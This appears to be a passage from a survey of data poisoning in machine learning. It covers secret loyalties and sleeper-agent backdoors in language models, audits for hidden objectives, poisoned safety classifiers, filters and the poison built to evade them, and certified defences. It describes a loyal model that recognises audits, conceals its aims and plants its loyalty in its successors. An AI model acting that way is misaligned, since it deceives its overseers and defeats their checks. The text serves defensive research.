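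It is only partly established that a model can be given a covert loyalty, even by someone with full control of fine-tuning. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty, in which the model judges for itself when to act and what to do.

### Whether a disposition would last

The usual evidence for the third premise is *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. As Vir and Bhatnagar recount, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training against inputs that provoke the bad behaviour). Adversarial training could also teach the models to hide the backdoor better. However, the study tested fixed triggers that the researchers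 had planted directly in a finished chat model.

Poison added during pretraining has to survive more training before the model is deployed. The agent backdoor survived, but it also had a fixed trigger and a fixed command. Planted preferences and beliefs are more like a loyalty because they have no trigger. They lasted in some experiments but mostly faded in others.

Most of the evidence for covert loyalties comes from deliberate fine-tuning, including the work on emergent misalignment, subliminal learning, Phantom Transfer, the planted loyalties and *Sleeper Agents*. Experiments that simulate an outsider poisoning pretraining data have produced gibberish, leaked prompts, shifted preferences and fixed commands, but no hidden objectives.

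Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether pretraining poison could instil a sophisticated loyalty, because this may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows. But they also argue that the difference between a simple bias and a scheming loyalty may lie mainly in how capable the model is, so poison that only biases a model today might have much worse effects on a future one. Models poisoned with documents that state a behaviour as fact provide some support for this, since they applied what they had read in a format the poison never used. However, applying a stated rule is much easier than working out what would help a principal in a new situation.

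### What audits find

In the auditing game of Marks and colleagues (2025), some researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, and other teams with different levels of access tried to discover it. Lamerton and Roger report that methods that examine the model's internals could recover the objective, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. The research agenda, which they also co-wrote, says that direct questioning had mixed success.

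AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale with an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. The auditor could talk to each model and then make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and in 58.0% when it also had the most helpful extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

These averages combine very different results. Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users in 17. When it could also read transcripts from a second automated auditing system, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in 37. Trying a different audit may therefore help more than repeating the same one.

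The type of training data also mattered. On models trained with documents, the best tool raised success to between 83% and 87%. An outsider could plant documents, so this result is fairly reassuring. Many of the models also readily admitted their behaviour until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, and someone who can only publish web pages could not do that later training. However, the auditor knew there was something to find, which a real auditor would not.

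Other results are less encouraging. Lamerton and Roger found that audits relying only on conversation and sampled text mostly missed the narrow loyalties they tested, although a language model that read samples of the training data could identify poisoned examples. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of a model with a plain preference for Reagan, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

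Forethought judged in January 2026 that such audits could probably catch a covert loyalty in today's models. Lamerton and Roger's results from May don't necessarily contradict this, because they built less ambitious loyalties than the ones Forethought was mainly concerned with. A loyalty that affects many situations gives an auditor more chances to notice it, so an attacker with today's models has to trade usefulness against secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne expect that to change. They consider sophisticated loyalties the most severe long-term threat because a capable enough model could recognise an audit and conceal its aims. A loyalty that affected many situations would then no longer be easier to detect.

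### Where the model is used

AI models already have some influence that a principal might want. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. A model that slanted intelligence reports or weakened software could do serious damage. The coup scenario requires much more influence, and Forethought thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research. A loyal model that did most of a company's research could tamper with its successors' training so that they inherited the loyalty, and one successful attack would then affect every later model.

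According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, robust monitoring during use could restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. But many monitors are also trained models, so an attacker with access to the training process might poison the monitor as well. The agenda cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

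Forethought favours keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data, combined with audits and protection against swapped models. It thinks companies will probably have all three by the time the risk becomes catastrophic, partly because AI will have made the engineering easier. Such records would mainly hinder insiders, since a poisoned web page would appear in them like any other page.

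## Finding and removing poisoned samples before training

Besides keeping hashes and origin records, the developer can find and remove suspicious samples from the dataset before training, which is called sanitization. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe the reasoning in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*: poisoned samples similar to clean data would hardly change the model, so the attacker has to make them different, and the developer can discard whatever looks different.

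A typical filter scores each sample by how unusual it is and removes the highest-scoring 5% of each class before training. Filters differ mainly in what they count as unusual. A shared weakness is that the developer has no clean copy of the data and must calibrate the filter on the poisoned dataset.

### Distances, accuracy and neighbours

A distance filter removes samples that are far from the mean of their class. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, this failed because clean points were already about 100 from the mean. A slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class means, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The score of a sample $x$ with label $y$ is

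$$s(x,y)=\big|(\mu_+-\mu_-)\cdot(x-\mu_y)\big|$$

In that example, most clean points are within 2 of their mean along any one line, so a poisoned point 100 away along the line between the classes would be obvious. An attacker can still place poisoned points just inside both limits.

Developers can also test how a sample affects the model. Nelson and colleagues proposed a method for spam filters called "reject on negative impact", in which the developer trains with and without a message and rejects it if it lowers accuracy on trusted mail. This works well against the dictionary attack, in which a single message changes the scores of thousands of words. It is much less useful against a targeted attack, because the trusted mail probably doesn't include the target. It can also miss poison spread over many samples, since a model trained without one of 250 poisoned documents is still poisoned by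 the other 249. For a large network, the repeated training would take far too much computation.

A nearest-neighbour check compares a sample's label with the labels of the $k$ samples closest to it in a network's feature space, and removes the sample if most of them disagree. It works well against a single feature-collision poison, such as an image labelled "dog" whose neighbours are all labelled "fish". But if $k=5$ and the attacker puts six such images in the same place, each has the other five as its nearest neighbours and passes. A larger $k$ would catch them but would also remove more genuine samples from small groups. Gradient matching doesn't require the poison to be near the target, so this check is less likely to detect it.

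### Spectral signatures

Backdoor poison may be hard to spot in the raw data but obvious in what the network learns from it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to adapt the robust estimators that look for directions with too much variance. They studied attacks that add a small mark to images of one class and label them as another. In such an image, the mark is the only evidence for the label, so the network learns to represent it strongly. Their method has six steps:

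1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the features $R(x_i)$ that a late layer of the network computes for every image.
3. Subtract the class average $\bar R$ from each.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one image's centred features in each row.
5. Score each image by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

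$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

6. Remove the highest scorers from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the developer expects, and train a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. In their main results with 500 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 90% to nearly 100% of marked test images before filtering. The filter left at most seven poisoned images, and after retraining the success rate was within a percentage point of a clean model's. With 250 poisoned images, the filter usually left ten or fewer but once left 57. That backdoor was the weakest, with a success rate of 74%, which fits the idea that the filter detects poisoned images by what the network has learned from them. The method did not work when applied directly to the pixels.

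Rare poison is harder to detect. Suppose poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of a class, and the clean and poisoned features each have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if their means are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart. That distance is about $11\sigma$ when $\varepsilon$ is 5%, but $77\sigma$ when it is 0.1%. The method may also work at smaller distances, because this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

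As written, the algorithm also discards at least 7,000 clean images, or 14%, because it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes to find 500 poisoned ones in total. Accuracy on clean test images didn't drop in these experiments.

An attacker can avoid leaving this signature. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poison with correct labels and no visible trigger, and tests it against the spectral filter. The filter searched only the class that contained the poison and could flag 135 images to find the 100 poisoned ones. It found none of them in most of the class pairs tested and almost half in one pair. It probably missed them because the features of the poisoned and clean images overlapped.

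Researchers have since applied the method to models of program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that the backdoors it examined worked every time, even at a poison rate of 1%. The method would be harder to use on a pretraining corpus because web text has no classes within which to compare samples. The developer would also need one full training run to find the poison and another to train without it.

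### Working back from a bad output

If a model has already produced a bad output, the developer can look for the training samples responsible. Influence functions, which attackers also use to design poison, can estimate how much each sample contributed to that output. The developer then inspects or deletes the samples with the most influence and retrains the model.

Using influence calculations to trace a bad output back to poisoned training samples works only after someone has seen the output, and a backdoor may not produce one until the attacker uses the trigger. The calculation can also miss poisoned samples because it multiplies by the gradient of the loss on each training sample, which is close to zero if the finished model has memorised that sample. Adding up influence over several training checkpoints reduces this problem, but for a large corpus it means computing gradients for a huge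 number of documents.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues tested five filters on linear support vector machines: the distance filter, the slab filter, one that removes samples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, one that removes samples the trained model fits badly, and one that removes samples outside the few directions that explain most of the data. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters, but they then designed three that did.

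One way to evade these three filters is to put the poisoned samples in tight clusters, which changes what the filters treat as normal. Each poisoned sample then has close neighbours, the model is more likely to fit the group, and the directions that explain the data are more likely to include it. Clustering also doesn't weaken the attack. For a two-class support vector machine with fixed limits on where samples may lie, Koh and colleagues prove that copies of just two poisoned samples, one in each class, can produce any model that many different poisoned samples can. Adding a little random noise keeps the copies from being exact duplicates.

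To get past the distance and slab filters, the attack treats their limits as constraints and searches for the most harmful samples within them. Clustering the poisoned samples doesn't defeat these filters the way it defeats others, because 3% poison barely moves the class means.

In two of the attacks, the attacker first picks a bad model for the victim to learn. This model's loss on the clean training data must be low enough that a small amount of poison can make it the best fit. The attacker then chooses samples that the bad model fits well but the current model does not. Training on these samples moves the current model towards the bad one, until the samples no longer look badly fitted. When the attacker did not pick a bad model first, the filter for badly fitted samples limited the error on the Enron spam dataset to 10%.

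The table shows the highest error that an attack achieved with 3% poison against the filter that limited it most. Each filter removed 5% of each class.

| Task | Training samples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dog or fish photos | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Enron email, spam or not | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
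| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

Filters worked best on the digits, which have many samples per feature and well-separated classes. Both properties may help, but the tests don't isolate their effects. The slab filter mattered there too, because 1% poison raised the error to 4% without it.

The attacker had several advantages, including knowing the clean training data, the test set and the training method, and controlling the labels. When the victim used a different loss function or trained for only one pass, the filter for badly fitted samples prevented much of the damage. The poison also had to pass only automatic checks, whereas a person might have noticed that a poisoned email's word counts could not come from a real message. Still, a filter that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed to evade it. Stronger regularisation, the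 penalty on complicated models, often increased the damage because the model became less able to fit the poison without getting clean samples wrong.

### Filters for web text

Developers of language models already filter their data heavily, but mostly to improve quality. A perplexity filter removes text that another language model finds hard to predict, such as garbled characters. A quality classifier gives higher scores to pages that resemble good reference text, such as Wikipedia or educational material. Deduplication removes repeated text because repeats waste computation and encourage memorisation.

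Each of these can catch some poison. Random tokens have a high perplexity, and deduplication can remove a message posted word for word on thousands of pages. But a fluent false claim is as predictable as a true one. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a planted comment claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, and the page with the comment scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic. Removing duplicate documents made no difference to their planted comments. The same comment under two different articles produces two different documents. Comparing shorter passages would catch exact copies, but an attacker can have a language model reword each one.

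A language model can also read the training data and look for poison. This worked on the fine-tuning data Lamerton and Roger used to study narrow loyalties, but not on the data from Draganov and colleagues, where the poisoned answers looked ordinary. Both datasets were far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

### Why a good detector may not be enough

Even a detector with a low error rate makes many mistakes on a large corpus. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 99% of poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. It flags about 10 million clean documents and 247 or 248 poisoned ones, so only about one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned. Checking them all by hand, at a minute each, would take one person more than 80 working years.

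The developer can delete everything the detector flags without checking it. This removes 1% of the clean data and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. That is a good result against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, although the developer may never learn that there was an attack.

An attacker who expects the detector can plant 25,000 documents, of which about 250 will remain. If about 4% of successful comments would reach the training set without the detector, the attacker now needs about 630,000 successful comments instead of 6,300. This hundredfold increase may deter some attackers, but the calculation holds only if the detector still catches 99% of the poison. An attacker who can test documents against the same detector, or a similar one, can plant only those that pass.

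### A trigger that never appears in the data

A developer who suspects a particular trigger could search the corpus for it. That would not work against the method in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which teaches a model a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data. The researchers developed it so that dataset owners could prove that someone trained a model on their text.

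The method is a text version of gradient matching. The owner picks a 256-token prompt and a short random response, then searches for other text whose gradient in a surrogate model has nearly the same direction. Text can't be altered in tiny steps the way pixels can, so the search adjusts the probability of each possible token at each position and draws the final text from those probabilities.

Bouaziz and colleagues added this text to the pretraining data of models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, where it made up less than 0.005% of tokens. In the largest model, tokens of the secret responses appeared among the most likely predictions so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about $10^{-55}$. This is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the text, but not that it would reliably write the responses, because the test counts any response token among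 the model's top few candidates. Putting the secret directly into the data worked better. The researchers tested only harmless responses and did not test whether the effect survives post-training.

The poison was also easy to find by other means, because it looked like a jumble of unrelated words. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would work too, but this is harder to judge because they report perplexity only for the poison, not for clean text. The method defeats a search for the trigger but not an ordinary corpus filter. Fluent text with the same effect would be much more worrying, but they have not produced any.

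### Rewriting the corpus

A developer can also rewrite all the training data instead of looking for the poisoned samples. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison. They planted each kind in documents that had passed all the quality filters, split each document into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the paragraphs in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Documents | Share that survived |
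|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the prompt | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | trigger 6.7%, answer 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it removes poison that depends on exact characters but keeps most poison that consists of a claim. Removing the trigger should usually be enough to disable a backdoor, even if the harmful answer remains. However, the test used artificial triggers. A trigger that is part of the text's meaning, such as the file path in the declarations of Hu and colleagues, might survive paraphrasing much more often.

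Rewriting may weaken the claims that survive it. Only 34.3% of the documents kept both the brand claim and its question-and-answer format after rewriting. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, brand preferences planted without such a format had disappeared after fine-tuning. But they didn't train models on the rewritten text, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

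## Training methods with guarantees against poisoning

Some training methods, unlike filters, provide a certificate, which is a proof that poisoning cannot change a given prediction unless the attacker exceeds a stated budget.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a model labels a lorry as a ship with a certificate of 50, an attacker can't alter that label by making 50 or fewer changes to the training set. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of changes. This measure assumes that the attacker can choose a different set of changes for each test input, so the model's accuracy after training on any single poisoned dataset may be higher.

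The developer doesn't need clean data to compute a certificate, because the proof covers any two datasets that differ by at most the stated number of changes. If the certificate for the developer's data is 50, and the attacker made at most 50 changes to that data, training on the clean data would have given the same prediction.

### Voting among models that share no data

The best-known method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA). Like the learner of Hanneke and colleagues, it trains models on separate groups of samples:

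1. Compute a number from each training sample, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and use it to assign the sample to one of $k$ parts. The rule that produces the number is called a hash function.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all $k$ models and return the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class listed first wins.

The assignment of a sample to a part must depend only on the sample itself. If it depended on the sample's position in a file, inserting one sample would shift all the later ones into different parts. Each model must also depend only on its own part, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples before training and fix the random seeds. They had to correct borrowed code that rescaled images with constants computed from the whole training set.

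Adding or removing one sample then affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the strongest rival, which closes the gap between them by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the rival $n_2$, the certificate is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. (With several rivals, the smallest result counts.) Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380. The gap is 240, and 120 changes would make it 500 to 500. The certificate is therefore 120 if the winner also wins ties, and 119 if it doesn't. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. A certificate of 120 thus covers only 60 altered samples.

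No certificate can exceed $k/2$. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves less data for each model. In the table, the median certificate is the number of changes at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
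| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On MNIST, the guarantee lowers accuracy by a few percentage points. On CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network classifies well over 90% of images correctly, the guarantee lowers accuracy by more than 20 points and covers nine changes to the 50,000 training images. The clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 typically altered 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes, two per image. Real attacks may need far more changes than the guarantee covers, because the proof assumes that a single sample can completely control a model.

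The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images and take only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a median certificate of 392 flipped labels.

### Getting larger certificates from the votes

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) split the data into $kd$ small parts and send each part to $d$ of $kd$ models. A poisoned sample still reaches $1/k$ of the models, but the developer can now check how those models vote. Suppose a part goes to four models, of which two vote for the winner, one for the rival and one for a third class. An attacker who controls all four can reduce the winner's lead over the rival by at most $2+2+0+1=5$, whereas a certificate that ignored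 the votes would have to assume 8.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the models that vote for neither of the top two classes. The first round picks the top two, and in the second every model chooses between them according to its internal scores. Suppose 400 of 1,000 models vote for "cat", 300 for "dog" and the rest for other classes, none of which gets more than 40 votes. An ordinary vote gives a certificate of about 50. If 200 of the remaining 300 models prefer "cat" to "dog", the second round ends 600 to 400 and the certificate rises to about 100. The attacker could also try to knock "cat" out in the first round or replace "dog" with a less popular class in the second, and the certificate depends on whichever attack needs the fewest changes. Here, both of these alternatives would take more than 100.

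The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with each model trained on a fiftieth of the data.

| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| DPA with 32 models per part and run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

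The last method averages the scores of 32 models trained on the same part, and each part then gets one vote. Most of its gain comes from this averaging, since the run-off added at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. Adding a run-off to plain DPA requires no extra training, but it slightly reduces accuracy on clean data.

Training many models need not take more computation than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used narrower networks for smaller parts of the training set. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, they trained 16 models in 2.9 hours, versus 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. However, classifying the 50,000 test images took up to eight times as long. Even a unanimous vote of 16 models certifies a prediction against at most eight changes, in a dataset of nearly 1.3 million images.

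### Guarantees from randomness

In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a defense against label flipping in which the developer flips each training label at random with a fixed probability and takes the most common prediction over many such noisy datasets. With two classes and a flip probability of 40%, an attacker who flips one label makes any given noisy dataset at most $0.6/0.4=1.5$ times as likely. A wrong answer that wins in 0.1% of noisy datasets therefore wins in at most $0.1\%\times1.5^{r}$ after $r$ flips. This stays below half for up to 15 flips, so that many flips cannot change the prediction. Tighter calculations can guarantee the prediction against more flips.

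This technique, called randomised smoothing, normally requires training many models. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided that by using linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the result directly. According to Levine and Feizi, accuracy on MNIST was below 60%, and most images had no certificate against 200 flips.

Bagging trains each model on a random selection of samples, and the models vote on each prediction. If an attacker adds 20 samples to 50,000 and each model draws 500, about 18% of the models get at least one poisoned sample, so at most about 18% of the votes can change. Jia, Cao and Gong turned this limit into a certificate in 2021. Developers can't train a model on every possible selection, so they have to estimate the vote shares, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Wang and colleagues report that bagging certified under 40% of CIFAR-10 images against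 ten changes, compared with 46% for DPA, although bagging's certificates cover a somewhat more general attacker.

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training sample, usually in order to protect people's data. The standard training method caps each sample's gradient and adds random noise to every step. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in $r$ samples, and any set $S$ of possible models,

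$$P\big(\text{model from } D' \in S\big)\;\le\; e^{r\varepsilon}\,P\big(\text{model from } D \in S\big)$$

In differential privacy, a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection but requires more noise. Ma, Zhu and Hsu studied differential privacy as a defence against poisoning in 2019. If clean training has a 1% chance of producing a model the attacker would like, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, then 20 poisoned samples can raise that chance to at most 7.4%. With $\varepsilon=1$, the bound allows the chance to grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million, so it gives no protection. Differential privacy is therefore most useful against attacks that poison only a few samples.

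### Bounds on the trained model

In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published an early bound on average accuracy under poisoning. It assumes that a filter limits where poisoned samples can lie. The model's loss on the clean samples can't exceed its total loss on clean and poisoned samples together, which training minimizes. The developer can therefore bound the damage by searching for the permitted poison that makes this minimum as large as possible. The bound depends on the dataset, so it can show that one dataset is robust but not another. It works for linear models and assumes that test inputs resemble the clean training data.

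*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extended certificates to single neural networks. The method tracks a lower and an upper limit for every parameter during training. At each step, it works out how far any allowed poison could move the parameters, starting from anywhere within the current limits, and widens the limits to match. After training, it bounds the worst behaviour of any model within those limits. The method also covers backdoors. Developers can keep their usual training algorithm unless the poisoned samples can be arbitrarily extreme, in which case they need to cap the gradients.

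The limits can widen quickly. Suppose each batch has 100 samples, one of which may be poisoned, and the step size is 0.1. If the cap keeps each sample's gradient between −1 and 1, replacing one sample per batch can move a parameter by 0.002 in one step, or by 2 in 1,000 steps. The limits also widen because the clean samples' gradients depend on parameters that are no longer known exactly. The limits can therefore be correct but too wide to certify anything. Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on data about energy consumption, medical imaging and driving.

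*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers poisoning certificates, differential privacy and unlearning (removing the influence of particular samples) in one framework. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) bases certificates against backdoors on f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ.

### The lethal dose conjecture

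The Kearns–Li limit concerns average error. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison any defence could tolerate for one particular prediction. Let $N$ be the size of the training set and $n$ the number of clean samples that the most efficient learner needs to get the prediction right. They conjecture that

$$\text{tolerable poisoned samples}\;\lesssim\;\frac{N}{n}$$

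up to a constant factor. With $N=50{,}000$ and $n=500$, the limit is on the order of 100. At that dose, a random selection of 500 samples contains one poisoned sample on average.

They prove this relationship in simplified settings. In one, each of $m$ inputs has its own unrelated label, so a learner can only memorise the labels and needs about $m$ samples. As in the earlier example with 50 rare inputs, the attacker only has to replace every copy of the target input, about $N/m$ samples.

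If the conjecture holds, DPA is already close to the best possible defence. It can split $N$ training samples into $N/n$ parts, where $n$ is the number of samples each model needs, and certify up to half as many changes as there are parts. A learner that needs fewer samples would allow more parts, and so more certified changes. Wang and colleagues tested this with stronger data augmentation, which helped the models learn from less data. At similar accuracy, the number of changes DPA could certify roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of traffic signs.

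The conjecture seems too pessimistic for noisy data. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the learner must name the likelier side. The learner needs about 1,100 tosses to be right three times out of four, so with a million tosses $N/n$ is about 900. But the majority of all the tosses stays correct until the attacker turns about 10,000 heads into tails. The ratio of 10,000 to 900 grows without limit as the coin gets closer to fair, so a constant factor can't account for it. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) adds that the conjecture overestimates the effect of availability attacks, because the poison that changes one prediction may not change others.

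The conjecture implies that larger training sets can tolerate more poison, yet about 250 documents have been found to backdoor language models of different sizes. Both can be true, because the conjecture describes the best possible defence, while ordinary training puts every document into the same model. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the dataset could restore the advantage of a larger dataset. Suppose there were 1,000 parts of fixed size, and each model needed at least 100 poisoned documents to learn the backdoor. An attacker would need about 50,000 documents to control a majority, and twice as many if the corpus doubled. The certificate for 1,000 parts would still be at most 500 documents, because it assumes that one document is enough to control a model.

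### Certificates for language models

Voting over classes is hard to extend to generated text. Changing one token changes the context for all the later ones, and the models' votes may be split among many phrases that mean the same thing. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore certify two properties. Stability means that the attacker can't change the output at all, and validity means that they can't make the model produce a particular harmful output.

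Validity, meaning that no harmful token wins, is often easier to guarantee than an unchanged output. Suppose 1,000 models give one token 620 votes, a second 360 and a harmful one 20. Changing about 130 votes could make the second token win. To make the harmful one win, an attacker would have to change 314 votes, 287 from the first token and 27 from the second.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on a separate set of 100 examples of software-tool use. The median certificate guaranteed that changing up to 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, could not switch the answer to another valid tool call. This was almost the maximum possible. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning, so many answers were wrong whether or not they had a certificate. Producing an answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead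 of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would reduce this.

Results were weaker for preference training with 20 parts and models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. With run-off voting, on average, about the first eight tokens of an answer were stable against one change, but only about one token was stable against nine changes.

These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning or preference training. All the voting copies start from the same pretrained model, so they may all inherit any backdoor it already has. Published certificates don't seem to extend to large-scale pretraining, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls preventing poisoning in large language-model pipelines an open challenge.

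Voting is hard to apply to pretraining because certifying against 250 added documents takes at least 500 models and an almost unanimous vote. Splitting a corpus of ten trillion tokens among 500 models gives each one 20 billion tokens, roughly enough for a model of about 1 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have 500 small models instead of one large one. Methods that track limits on every parameter would have to do so for billions of parameters over a very long training run. Differential privacy at $\varepsilon=1$ would still allow 250 samples to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{250}$.

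### Defences without a certificate

Developers can still make poisoning harder by changing how they train the model. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue that only some of the poisoned samples in a targeted attack have much effect, and that the gradients of these samples become isolated from those of the rest of their class. Dropping isolated samples during training sharply reduced the success of two attacks, gradient matching and bullseye polytope. The method guarantees that training proceeds much as it would on the full dataset, but it does not guarantee that a new attack will fail. Li and colleagues describe defences that act after training, using a small clean dataset to detect a poisoned model, flag poisoned inputs or correct the model's behaviour.

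Voting can also help when the attacker poisons more data than the guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset with an attack meant to make a model mention chosen subjects, such as Tesla, in its answers. This was far more than the guarantee for a 20-model vote could cover, yet voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons, in the worst case from 48.9% to 5.7%. However, they used an existing attack, and one designed to defeat the vote might do better.

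## How realistic the experiments are and what has happened in practice

An experiment can exaggerate the danger of poisoning by giving the attacker more data or knowledge than an outsider could get. It can also exaggerate the strength of a defence by testing it only against older attacks. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) finds both faults in the research. Some attacks require control of the whole training set, and few researchers have tested a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

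### What a realistic test needs

A realistic test of an attack would meet these conditions:

- The attacker reaches the data by a route open to someone in their position, such as a web page or a contract to label images. The poison then goes through the same collection and filtering as everything else.
- The attacker does not know the clean data or the training recipe. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, hiding the victim's network made several attacks much less successful.
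- The victim trains from scratch if a real developer would, and then completes whatever training normally follows.
- The researchers repeat each attack, because runs with identical data can end very differently, as they did in *SilentCall*.
- The researchers give the poison budget as both a count and a share, and say what it is a share of.

Researchers often meet some of these conditions in one study and the rest in another. Souly and colleagues pretrained models from scratch and repeated each run, but placed the poison in the training data themselves. Graf and colleagues measured how many planted comments would reach a training set. The earlier estimate of about 6,300 successful comments combines the two studies, but Souly and colleagues used long documents with hundreds of random tokens, whereas the comments were short passages of ordinary text on a page about something else. The estimate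 therefore covers only getting the comments into a dataset, and the backdoor might still not work.

Experiments should also account for money and human effort. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 80% used benchmarks for their experiments. In a 2023 talk about the work, Apruzzese and colleagues added that only three of the papers gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

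They argue that real attackers choose the cheapest way to reach their goal, which may not involve attacking the model at all. For instance, a spammer may find it easier to reword a message than to corrupt the filter's training data. Their case studies are about evasion, so they support the argument about poisoning only by analogy. The prices of expired domains show that poisoning can also be cheap.

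### What practitioners report

Companies worry about poisoning more often than they report it. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020 and found that poisoning worried them more than any other attack on machine learning, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). Of the 139 practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed, 24 had seen someone get around an AI system, but only two described poisoning.

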